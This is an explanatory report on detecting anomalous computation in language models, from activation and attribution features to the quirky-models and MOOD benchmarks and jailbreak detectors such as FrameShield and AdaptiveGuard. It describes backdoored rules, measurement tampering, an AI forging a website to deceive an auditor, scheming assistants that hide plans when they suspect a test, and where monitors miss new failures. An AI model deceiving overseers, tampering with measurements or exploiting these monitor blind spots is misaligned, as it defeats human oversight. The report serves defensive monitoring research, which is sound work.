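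In principle, a model's activations contain all the information needed to tell whether its computation is unusual, since two inputs with identical activations throughout the model would get the same answer for the same reasons. But a single distance from normal activations discards almost all of this information. A backdoor might depend on a small change in one direction, which normal variation in thousands of other directions would hide. Conversely, Xu's model may well have unusual activations when it adds unusually large numbers by its usual procedure.

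Attribution features are an attempt to measure what made a difference to the answer. They estimate the effect of each component, such as an attention head, which is one of several units in a layer that mix information between tokens. The most direct method is activation patching. Researchers replace a component's activations a with other values, a + δ, run the rest of the model again, and record the change in some measure M of the output:

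Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation, which assumes that the output changes in a straight line:

Δ̂ = ∇M · δ

The gradient, ∇M, lists how fast M changes as each activation changes. It is calculated in a backward pass. According to *AtP* (2024), two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all components for a pair of prompts.

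In the quirky-models detectors, M is the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", and the replacement is the head's average activation. Suppose a head has an activation of 3, its average is 1, and M rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation. Then δ is −2, and the estimated effect of the replacement on M is −1. The detector repeats this for every head in a layer and scores the resulting list of effects with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, just as it would score activations.

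This comes closer to measuring the reasons for an output. In the simplified diamond network, the part that represents a picture in front of the camera affects the output only when a thief uses one, and the resulting list of effects is unlike any in the trusted set. But the list is still not an explanation in Christiano's sense. It leaves out the connections between components, and a head can have its usual effect because of something unusual earlier in the network.

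Attribution detectors did somewhat worse than activation detectors overall in the quirky-models tests, but they sometimes worked where activation detectors were no better than chance. Combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the results.

EleutherAI also tried a feature called probe shift. The team trained a linear probe on a middle layer to predict the model's answers on trusted data, then compared each earlier component's estimated effect on the probe with its effect on the final answer. The two effects might differ if the model switches to another rule after the probe's layer.

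In a separate experiment, EleutherAI looked for the switch itself. It estimated the effect of single connections, from a component A to a later component B, when a prompt that triggers the faulty rule replaces an otherwise identical normal one:

ΔS = (o_A − o_A′) · ∂S/∂i_B

Here S is a measure of the output, o_A and o_A′ are A's outputs on the two prompts, and the last term is the gradient of S with respect to B's input. On several datasets, one connection between two late layers appeared to play a large part in switching between the rules. This method cannot serve as an anomaly detector because it requires known examples of the anomaly, but the result gives some support to the idea that a particular part of the network is responsible for the unusual behaviour.

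Attribution patching can be quite inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared attribution patching's estimates with the effects measured by activation patching and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be perfect). The estimates were typically about twice as large as the measured effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task. On the five most influential components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the difference between the largest and smallest true effects. In one small model, a head with the seventh-largest effect ranked 27th in the estimates.

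Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the nonlinear response of later layers. They add a correction, ½ δᵀHδ, where H describes how the gradient changes. On one GPT-2 task, this correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced it to 3% but took ten times as many backward passes.

In a small test on GPT-2, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error and that each component's error was similar from prompt to prompt. Recurring errors should do less damage in anomaly detection than in other uses, because they affect trusted and new cases alike and largely cancel out when the two are compared. However, the errors may be different when the model computes its answer in an unusual way, and those are the cases a detector has to catch.

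Functional attribution measures how well the model's behaviour on trusted examples accounts for its behaviour on a new case. Despite its similar name, it does not read activations.

### Online and offline detection

All the scores so far can be computed for each new case alone, with only the trusted set for comparison. This is called online detection, and developers need it to stop an anomaly the first time it occurs. In offline detection, they also have a pool of test cases, such as a week of logged requests, without labels showing which are anomalous. They can use the pool to find past anomalies and improve the detector.

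A pool helps because an outlier may look ordinary on its own. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) explain in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* that outliers may each lie at a normal distance from the average and from their neighbours, yet deviate slightly in the same direction. Together they shift the average or stretch the data in that direction. EleutherAI therefore expects offline detection to be easier when a model has only a few kinds of anomalous behaviour, each with many examples. If every anomaly is of a different kind, the pool may not help.

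The likelihood ratio is a simple offline score. Developers fit one Gaussian distribution to the trusted cases, p_T, and another to the pool, p_U. Then

L(x) = log p_U(x) − log p_T(x) = ½[D_T²(x) − D_U²(x)] + constant

where D_T and D_U are the Mahalanobis distances under the two distributions. A case scores high if it is typical of the pool but not of the trusted set. In the two-activation example, suppose the pool has the same average as the trusted set and the same variance of 9 in the first activation, but a variance of 3 instead of 1 in the second. The cases (6, 0) and (0, 2) both have a trusted distance of exactly 2, so an online detector cannot rank one above the other. Leaving out the constant, the likelihood ratio is 0 for (6, 0) and 1.33 for (0, 2), because the pool has extra variation only in the second activation.

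The likelihood ratio treats the whole pool as one group, although the pool usually contains normal cases as well as anomalous ones. To separate the two, the quirky-models researchers also tried a mixture of two Gaussians. The method estimates how likely each test case is to belong to each Gaussian, refits both Gaussians, and repeats until they stop changing.

The quantum entropy score focuses on the directions in which the pool varies more than the trusted set. Developers first rescale every test case with the trusted statistics, x̃ = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), so that trusted cases would have a variance of 1 in every direction. They then compute the covariance matrix of the rescaled pool, Σ̃. Any variance well above 1 is a sign that the pool contains something new. The score of a case is

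τ(x) = x̃ᵀ Q x̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp[α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)]

where I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The number α sets how strongly the score favours directions with excess variance. If α is 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows very large, only the direction with the most excess variance counts. The name comes from the formula's link to a measure of entropy in quantum physics, but the calculation runs on ordinary computers.

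In the same example, the rescaled pool has variances of 1 and 3. With α = 4, the two directions get weights of about 0.02 and 0.98, so (6, 0) scores 0.07 and (0, 2) scores 3.93.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) used this version of the score to find training images altered to plant a backdoor. Without a trusted set, the method estimated the statistics of the clean images from the contaminated data. In one test with 500 altered images, removing the highest-scoring images left 3 altered ones with α = 0, 118 with only the top direction, and none with α = 4. In a second test, with 250 altered images and two different triggers, the corresponding numbers were 69, 97 and 30.

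These scores can also be misleading when computed from a pool, because they respond to anything common in the pool and rare in the trusted set. In the quirky-models tests, the trusted questions were easy and the test questions were hard. When EleutherAI examined a middle layer on questions about city populations, the direction with the most variance separated the faulty rule from correct answering, but the direction with the second most variance separated the trusted questions from normal test questions. An offline detector would have counted both differences as evidence of an anomaly.

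## How well do anomaly detectors work when nobody is trying to fool them?

To evaluate an anomaly detector, researchers need a model that sometimes reaches its output by a second mechanism, and they need to know which inputs make it do so. Nobody has this information for ordinary models, so benchmark builders either train the second mechanism into a model or write the bad cases themselves. They don't design these cases to evade a detector, so the scores are probably higher than they would be against a determined adversary.

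### Measurement tampering

In an early attempt, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned ARC's diamond story into short Python programs. Each program creates a vault with a diamond in it, then runs a few actions by a protector and a robber. It ends with three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still come out positive because the vault contains an equally hard rock and earlier lines have rewritten the code that reports shine and contents.

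The trusted set consists of 5,000 programs built from 29 simple templates, none of which can falsify the measurements. Another 20,000 programs also use 76 harder templates. In 10% of these programs the measurements are all positive but the diamond is missing, and the training data does not label them. The task is to tell real diamonds from faked ones, starting from a language model that can predict the measurements. Another of the benchmark's four datasets contains stories by GPT-4 about an AI that must earn a certain profit but may instead forge a bank's website to deceive the auditor. The team's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left room for improvement.

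A poor score on this benchmark is hard to interpret. The model learns only to predict measurements, so a detector may fail because the model never represents whether the diamond is really there. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues avoided this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by training models to give the right answer in some contexts and a wrong one in others.

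### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. They trained a separate copy of each model on each set, which made 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model should answer correctly if the prompt names Alice and follow a faulty rule if it names Bob. When the question is whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere, Bob's rule is to say yes if the city lies east of Greenwich, which is right for Tokyo and wrong for Sydney. His other rules include calling a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words, and accepting a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

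The trusted set contains only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter, and the detector has to separate Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter. This imitates the situation of a developer who can check a model's answers only where the questions are easy for people. A good detector therefore has to ignore the change in difficulty and respond to the change in method.

The original detector used a probe in every layer, each trained to predict the model's answer to Alice's easy questions. It computed the Mahalanobis distance between the probes' combined outputs and the trusted average. With the best kinds of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.95. It was close to 1 on almost every task where the model had clearly learned to answer differently as Bob.

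However, the design was flawed because every normal prompt contained the word "Alice" and no quirky prompt did, so a detector could get a perfect score just by registering that the name was missing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The models learned all 32 during fine-tuning, but the trusted prompts used only four of the Alice-like names. The test prompts used the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve of the Bob-like ones, so every name in the test was new to the detector, whether the prompt was normal or quirky.

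This made the task harder. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations, the AUROC fell or stayed the same on every task except modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock), and many of the falls were large. The older, probe-based method also did much worse, although EleutherAI had expected it to hold up because a good probe for the answer should ignore the name. Part of the original 0.95 probably came from recognising "Alice".

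### Results on Mistral and Llama

With the new names, the online Mahalanobis detector averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. The local outlier factor did slightly better, at 0.846 and 0.762. Both detectors' results varied greatly between tasks. The table gives the AUROC of two activation-based detectors, the local outlier factor (online) and quantum entropy (offline), with scores combined across layers.

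| Task | Outlier factor, Mistral | Outlier factor, Llama | Quantum entropy, Mistral | Quantum entropy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | – | 0.92 | – | 1.00 |
| City population | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Review sentiment | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
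| Hemisphere | 0.85 | 0.58* | 1.00 | 0.62* |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.51 | 0.56* | 0.81 | 0.57* |
| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.57* | 0.64 | 0.39* |

\* Llama did not properly learn Bob's rule.

The detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic but often no better than guessing elsewhere. The paper reports only AUROC, so recall at a low false positive rate could still be poor outside arithmetic.

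The asterisks matter for the comparison between models. On some tasks the fine-tuned model began to overfit before it had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, which left no anomaly to detect. The researchers say they excluded such cases, and they dropped a task about who wrote which book for both models. But Llama's average of 0.741 is exactly the mean of all ten tasks in the table, including the three on which it did not become quirky. Without those three, the Mahalanobis detector's average rises to 0.86. That figure is also misleading, because five of the remaining seven tasks are arithmetic. The fairest comparison outside arithmetic uses population and sentiment, where both models learned Bob's rule. Detection was worse on Llama for both tasks, and on population the local outlier factor's score fell from almost perfect to 0.58.

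In two tasks, the correct answer also depends almost entirely on whether the question is easy or hard. The population task asks whether a city has more than 30,000 people, and its easy questions are about large cities, so the answer is yes for the easy questions and no for the hard ones. A detector trained on Alice's easy questions therefore has no example of her answering no. The science questions have a similar imbalance by accident, with "true" the answer to over 99% of the easy ones and "false" the answer to over 99% of the hard ones. Every test question therefore differs from the training data, whichever character answers it. The researchers kept both tasks to see how the detectors would handle this shift. On Mistral, the detectors coped with the population questions but not the science questions, so the imbalance alone doesn't determine the result.

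### What success depended on

The best predictor of a detector's score was how far apart the two modes lay in the activations. For each layer, the researchers took the average activations on Alice's test prompts and on Bob's, and computed

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

where Tr(Σ) is the variance of all the test prompts, added up over all directions. The Mahalanobis detector never did well when S was below 0.01, and seldom did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were the main exception.

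A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations that vary independently and equally, each following a bell curve. If S is 0.01, Bob's average lies 6.4 standard deviations from Alice's in one direction, and a probe trained on labelled examples of both could separate them almost perfectly. But the Mahalanobis distance also includes variation in the other 4,095 directions. Bob's prompts raise D² by only 41 on average, while D² has a standard deviation of about 91, so the AUROC is about 0.63. If S is 0.1, the AUROC is above 0.99. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so these numbers are only a guide. They show that an anomaly detector can fail even when the activations contain enough information to separate Bob from Alice, because without labels it can't learn which direction separates them.

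EleutherAI found that Llama's two modes were closer together than Mistral's, and that this explained the detectors' lower scores on Llama well. Llama was also less quirky. It was less confident in its answers outside arithmetic, and its answers as Bob leaned more towards the truth. But the detectors also failed on some tasks where Llama was clearly quirky. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and it made its work on anomaly detection a lower priority.

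Developers can't infer the separation from a model's answers. Across models and tasks, the gap between Alice's and Bob's outputs was only weakly related to the gap between their activations (R² = 0.09 to 0.18, depending on how EleutherAI measured it). Developers also can't compute S in advance, because that requires examples of Bob. They would have to deploy the detector without knowing whether their task resembled addition or sentiment.

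Llama 3.1 8B is the more capable of the two models, which raises the possibility that more capable models are harder to monitor this way. But two models are too few to tell, and they differ in many ways besides capability.

### Attribution and whole batches

Neither activations nor attributions were consistently better features for detecting anomalies. In EleutherAI's first round of tests on Mistral, the best online detector based on activations averaged 0.87, and the best online ones based on attribution or probe shift averaged about 0.85. In the later paper, attribution was slightly ahead on Mistral, at 0.85, but behind on Llama, where the Mahalanobis distance on attributions averaged only 0.64.

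Attribution did help on one task, where the model says whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Bob's rule is to check for words like "not" and "never". On Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.51 on activations and 0.96 on attributions. EleutherAI suggests that attribution could help if a model computes both Alice's and Bob's answers for every prompt and chooses between them only at the end. The same features would then be active in both modes, and only their effect on the answer would differ. This explanation has not been confirmed for the implication task. On Mistral's sentiment task, the same attribution detector scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

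Results also depend on which layers the detector uses. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral's population questions, the Mahalanobis distance scored an average of 0.64 when it used a single layer and 1.00 when the scores from all layers were added together. Combining layers is a sensible default for developers who have no anomalies to help them choose the best layer. It doesn't help when no layer is informative, and on Llama's population questions the combined score was 0.49.

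The quantum entropy score, which uses the whole test batch, gave the largest improvement, averaging 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. On Mistral's sentiment questions it reached 0.98, compared with 0.66 for the local outlier factor. Access to the batch was not enough by itself, since the likelihood ratio and the mixture of two Gaussians use the same batch but averaged 0.83 and 0.78 on Mistral, no better than the online detectors. The benchmark suits batch methods unusually well because Bob has a single faulty rule per task and there are many examples of it.

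The researchers also trained a fixed-concept probe on misconceptions and correct statements, hoping that Bob's answers would look like misconceptions inside the model. It averaged 0.64 on Mistral, well below the anomaly detectors, although it reached 0.91 on the population questions. This is modest evidence for the main argument for anomaly detection, since the concept was a reasonable guess at what was wrong with Bob's answers and the probe still missed most of it.

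### Detecting the rule or detecting the name

A detector could score well on these tests without responding to Bob's way of answering. During fine-tuning, the model has to learn which names are Bob-like, and it presumably represents this in its activations. The detector could pick up that signal even if the model then answered normally.

Mistral's modular addition looks like a case of this. The researchers list it among the tasks on which the model failed to learn Bob's behaviour, yet the detectors reached an AUROC of about 1. The detectors also did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would not (0.83 and 0.79 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral). This fits Christiano's definition, under which a detector should flag Bob even when his faulty rule happens to give the right answer, because the reason is different. But a detector that responded to Bob-like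 names would produce the same scores.

If the detectors are partly recognising names, the arithmetic results are weaker evidence about real anomalies than they seem. Detection is probably easier in this test because the trigger is a simple name, written in plain text in every quirky prompt, and the faulty rules are simple too. Fine-tuning on one narrow task may also create a cleaner switch between modes than a model would develop in ordinary training. The jump from easy to hard questions makes detection harder, perhaps harder than it would be for a company that can collect trusted examples of every difficulty. It is therefore unclear how the scores would change for a large model with a fault that nobody planted. The paper concludes that the methods may be useful where the stakes are low, and that high-stakes use would need better detectors and benchmarks closer to the intended task.

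EleutherAI also tested the Mahalanobis detector on images subtly altered to make a classifier mislabel them. Its performance again depended on the model. It detected the altered images with an AUROC of around 0.8 in an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance in one trained to resist such images.

### Seven failures left out of the training data

A newer benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), replaces the quirks with failures that resemble those of real assistants. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use it to test how monitors handle unforeseen failures. Commercial monitors have already been trained on vast collections of known failures, so the team trained its own on a deliberately limited set of about 85,000 conversations labeled safe or unsafe, and held out seven kinds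 of failure for testing. A language model checked samples of the training data for examples of the held-out failures and rarely found any.

The basic monitor is a guard model, meaning a language model fine-tuned to classify whole conversations as safe or unsafe. It learns harm from labels, as a harm probe does, but training adjusts the whole model and not just a small classifier. Feng and colleagues then added an anomaly score to the guard's own score:

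S_combined = S_guard + λ · S_anomaly

They chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce recall on the familiar kind of unsafe conversation, so they did not use the unforeseen failures to set λ. One anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations. Another was perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text and can be computed without activations. The table shows recall with a guard based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, when the threshold flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

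| Failure | What the assistant does | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | complies with a disguised harmful request | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | pretends that a tool exists or that a failed call worked | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | takes harmful actions with tools and conceals them | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
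| Insecure code | writes code with security holes | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | suspects a test and hides a long-term plan | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | tries to direct the user's life | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 39% to 45%. That average also includes unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, and every version in the table catches about 91% of those. Over the seven new failures alone, recall rose from 31% to 38% with the Mahalanobis distance and to 39% with both scores. Recall on the new failures is therefore lower than the overall average, but its relative improvement is somewhat larger.

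Most of the gain comes from jailbreaks and scheming. The monitor still detects very little of the insecure code or either kind of tool deception. It flags 1.8% of the insecure code examples, hardly more than the 1% of safe conversations it flags by mistake. Perplexity was little use on tool deception because only a few words in such a conversation are surprising, and averaging over the whole text dilutes their effect. A sycophantic reply stands out more because it is full of unusual flattery.

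The benefit also shrinks when the threshold is stricter. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the paper's average recall from 44% to 56% at a false positive rate of 2%, but only from 34% to 35% at a rate of 0.5%. A monitor that screens millions of conversations would need a rate well below 0.5%, where these results give little reason to expect the distance to help much.

The effect of model size looks more encouraging here than in the results from the quirky models. With guards based on Qwen2.5, recall over the seven failures rose steadily as the models grew from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The smallest guard reached 30% recall with both anomaly scores, slightly more than the 28% the largest reached without them. With Gemma, recall with both scores rose to 39% at 9 billion parameters, then fell to 33% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did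 not suit the largest model.

As an alternative, they also trained the guard on more kinds of labelled failure, using six of the seven and testing it on the one left out. For the smallest Gemma model, recall on scheming rose from 14% to 70%, a far bigger gain than any anomaly score achieved, but recall on insecure code rose only from zero to 0.3%. Labelling more kinds of failure can help a lot with an unforeseen one, but only if it has something in common with the failures that developers did foresee.

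MOOD tests anomaly detection in a looser sense than Christiano's. Its Mahalanobis detector uses activations from the guard as it processes a finished conversation, not from the assistant that wrote the reply, so it can flag an unusual conversation but can't show why the assistant replied as it did. The detector also depends on the harm labels it is meant to supplement, since the gain in recall appeared only with activations from after Gemma was trained on safe and unsafe examples. With activations from before that training, recall over the seven failures was 32%, barely above the guard alone.

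That training may explain the blind spots. Conversations of familiar kinds lay mostly along one line in the guard's activations, from safe to unsafe. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model discards distinctions that don't matter for its training data, so a new kind of failure can look familiar. Harmless conversations can also look strange. When the team translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 of the Swahili conversations to the detector's trusted set reduced this to 7.6% without lowering average recall.

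## Does unusual computation mean harmful computation?

The false alarms on Swahili conversations in the MOOD tests illustrate a wider problem. Anomaly detection detects harm only to the extent that harmful cases are unusual inside the model and harmless cases are not. But a model may handle a harmless request in a way that never occurred in the trusted set, or answer a harmful request just as it answers everything else. When Filan (2023) asked Mark Xu how a detector could rule out bad behaviour without ruling out a lot of good behaviour, Xu called this the heart of the issue.

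### Harmless requests that the model handles in a new way

Xu compares the problem with quality control in a factory. The factory measures its widgets and rejects any that lie more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Nobody has to know what is wrong with a rejected widget, and throwing away a good one now and then costs little. But people want a general-purpose AI system to cope with situations that nobody foresaw. If a meteor were heading for Earth, an extraordinary attempt by the AI to deflect it and an AI rebellion during the distraction would both be new, but Xu would want only the first.

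Trivial changes can also be flagged as anomalies. To catch the model that behaves well until day 50, Xu proposed flagging any internal check that always gave one result in training and now gives another. Under that rule, a model that saw only dates before 2024 in training would be flagged on January 1, 2024. Xu accepts that the rule would flag too much.

The difficulty is smaller when new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones. Developers can then flag everything missing from the trusted set, and collect more trusted cases until few harmless ones are missing. Xu estimates that a million trusted cases would reduce the false positive rate to roughly one in a million, because anything more common would probably have appeared already.

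A single rare harmless mechanism causes few false alarms, but many of them together can cause far more. Suppose a model has 10,000 harmless ways of handling rare requests and uses each one, on average, once in a million requests. Each has a 37% chance of being absent from a trusted set of a million requests, so the set lacks about 3,700 of them. Together, the missing mechanisms cause about 3,700 false alarms per million new requests.

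ARC gives an extreme example of the same problem, in which a billion mechanisms each account for a billionth of the cases where the diamond appears safe. If tampering could be equally rare, the test with ε can't distinguish any one of these mechanisms from tampering. ARC considers such false alarms manageable because developers could choose a smaller ε, or have the AI propose plans that succeed for about the same mix of reasons as in the trusted set.

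Neither remedy helps when the new cases come from a different source, such as users who write in another language or a tool built after developers collected the trusted set. More data from the old source would not include these cases.

### False alarms in a million requests

How many of a detector's alarms are real depends on how rare harm is. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a detector has 90% recall. It flags 90 of the harmful requests. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

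hR / [hR + (1 − h)F]

| False positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.89% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

At a rate of 1%, a reviewer who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 336 hours to find 90 harmful requests.

The same arithmetic applies to harm probes. What makes it worse for anomaly detectors is that developers set the threshold on familiar cases, so the chosen rate holds only for requests of familiar kinds. If 4% of the harmless traffic set off false alarms as often as Swahili did in the MOOD tests (98.4% of the time), the overall false positive rate would be

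0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 98.4% ≈ 4.9%

The developers would have chosen the second row of the table and received something close to the first.

### Harmful requests that the model handles as usual

Some harmful requests produce the same activations as harmless ones. Suppose two people ask, in the same words, which common medicines are dangerous together, one to protect a relative and the other to poison a relative. The activations are identical, so any detector that relies on them, whether an anomaly detector or a harm probe, gives both requests the same score.

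Anomaly detectors can also miss requests that are recognisably harmful. Under Christiano's definition, a reply isn't anomalous if the model fails to refuse and helps as usual. Today's detectors might still flag the request, but only if it were unlike anything in the trusted set. If a company serves chemists and security engineers, its trusted set will include many requests that resemble harmful ones.

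Early evidence suggested that most harmful requests look different from ordinary ones. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold two kinds of conversation with Anthropic's early models. In one, the crowdworkers asked for help with tasks such as editing a document or making a decision. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery. The researchers found that they could reject most strange and harmful requests by measuring how far each request lay from the helpful conversations, using few or no harmful examples.

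However, the result groups strange requests with harmful ones. A general-purpose assistant needs to tell them apart, unlike one that can acceptably refuse anything odd. The test was also fairly easy, because people trying to provoke a model write about different subjects, and in a different tone, from people who want a document edited.

### Looking for an unusual framing

One way to reduce false alarms is to look for anomalies in only part of the activations. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, treat a prompt as a combination of a goal, such as cheating in an online exam, and a framing, such as a film script in which a character cheats. They borrow from research on how wording affects human decisions, where people respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". In their account, a task has several considerations for and against it, and the framing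 determines how much each one counts. The language model complies if

ω(F) · (r − b) > U

where r lists the rewards of doing the task, b lists the penalties, ω(F) lists the weights that the framing F gives them, and U is a threshold the model learned in training.

Suppose usefulness contributes 4, harm contributes −6, and U is 0. If a plain request gives both a weight of 0.5, the total is −1 and the model refuses. If a fictional framing of the same task gives usefulness a weight of 0.8 and harm 0.2, the total is 2 and the model complies.

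To separate the two factors, Farzam and colleagues built pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and pairs that share a framing but differ in goal. They trained a small network to split a model's activations into a goal part and a framing part. Training makes the goal parts similar for prompts with the same goal, and the framing parts similar for prompts with the same framing. It also discourages overlap between the two parts and requires that together they reconstruct the original activations. Their anomaly detector, FrameShield, examines only the framing part. They report that it improved jailbreak detection across several model families and added very little computation.

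A harmless question about a new subject should not trigger such a detector if its framing is ordinary, but a novelist's sincere request for a film script might. A harmful request in plain words probably would not trigger it, because its framing is also ordinary, so developers would have to rely on the model to refuse. FrameShield also depends on some prior knowledge about misuse. Its paired prompts come from existing collections of jailbreaks and safety tests, which help determine which part of the activations counts as framing.

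### Using novelty to find new jailbreaks

An anomaly detector can also look for new jailbreaks without deciding on its own what is harmful. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *AdaptiveGuard* after working with Transurban, a toll-road company building a customer-service assistant. They first tested LlamaGuard-8B, a language model that screens prompts. It blocked 72% of 100 unsafe prompts in plain language, but 50%, 20% and 12% when the team disguised them in three different ways.

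AdaptiveGuard uses GPT-2, a much smaller language model, to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. It also computes each prompt's Mahalanobis distance from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe prompt in its training data, and treats the prompt as novel if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold:

min{D_safe(x), D_unsafe(x)} > τ

A familiar kind of harmful prompt lies close to the unsafe average, so the novelty detector doesn't flag it and the classifier handles it. A novel prompt triggers a small update to the guard. The detector found 95.5% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. The guard's defense against a new type of jailbreak peaked after a median of two updates, and the guard kept most of its accuracy on familiar prompts.

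The 96.8% figure depends on how many of the test prompts were jailbreaks. If half of them were, the false positive rate would be about 3%. If 100 in a million requests were harmful, the same detector would raise more than 30,000 false alarms, and about 0.3% of its alarms would be real. If the guard learned to block everything flagged as novel, each false alarm could also lead it to refuse similar harmless requests in future.

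Yang and colleagues trained AdaptiveGuard to treat labelled safe and unsafe prompts as familiar and an extra set of jailbreaks as novel. A penalty during training pushed the two groups apart on a score computed from the model's output. The high recall may therefore depend partly on how closely the new jailbreaks resemble those in the extra set.

### What changes when harmful examples return to training

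Two detectors for models that accept both images and text allow a more direct comparison. JailDAM trains an autoencoder only on harmless inputs and uses the reconstruction error as its anomaly score. Representational contrastive scoring (RCS) also learns from malicious inputs, and checks whether a new input is closer to the harmless group or the malicious one. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), RCS's developers report better results than JailDAM's and attribute them to the contrast between the two groups.

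The advantage is easy to understand, because a detector trained only on harmless cases has no way to learn which differences matter. But a contrastive detector can lose its sensitivity to new kinds of harm. Let μ_H and μ_M be the average activations of the harmless and malicious examples, and suppose that both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ. A simple contrastive score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the harmless average minus the squared distance from the malicious one. The terms that are quadratic in x cancel out, which leaves

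D_H²(x) − D_M²(x) = 2(μ_M − μ_H)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + constant

The score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, which is the same form as a linear harm probe. If the two groups have different covariance matrices, or if the detector compares nearest neighbours, the score is no longer linear, but it still depends on which malicious examples the developers collected.

Suppose a layer has two activations, each with a variance of 1 in both groups, and the harmless average is (0, 0) and the malicious average is (4, 0). The contrastive score is then 8x₁ − 16. In the table, the harmless-only detector flags distances above 3, and the contrastive detector flags scores above 0.

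| Request | Activations | Distance from harmless average | Harmless-only detector | Contrastive score | Contrastive detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 | passes | −8 | passes |
| Familiar jailbreak | (4, 1) | 4.1 | flags | 16 | flags |
| Harmless but new | (0, 5) | 5 | flags | −16 | passes |
| New kind of harm | (0, −5) | 5 | flags | −16 | passes |
| Harmful but handled as usual | (1, −1) | 1.4 | passes | −8 | passes |

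The contrastive detector avoids a false alarm on the new but harmless request, but misses the new kind of harm for the same reason. AdaptiveGuard's rule would mark both as novel, since each is 5 from the harmless average and 6.4 from the malicious one, but it would not distinguish the harmful request from the harmless one. None of the three methods catches the last request.

Training on harmful examples doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate either. Azov and colleagues compared their own detector with the nearest-neighbour version of RCS on Phi-3.5. RCS wrongly flagged 32% of harmless text prompts, compared with 0.5% for their detector, although RCS had the higher overall score for finding malicious inputs. Azov and colleagues were evaluating a competitor to their own method, but both detectors learned from harmless and harmful examples, and the team used matched procedures to choose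 their settings.

### A new defence of the diamond

Harmless novelty is an even harder problem for ARC's theoretical work, because ARC wants a method that will work for AI systems far more capable than people. ARC recommends posts by its former researcher David Matolcsi to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

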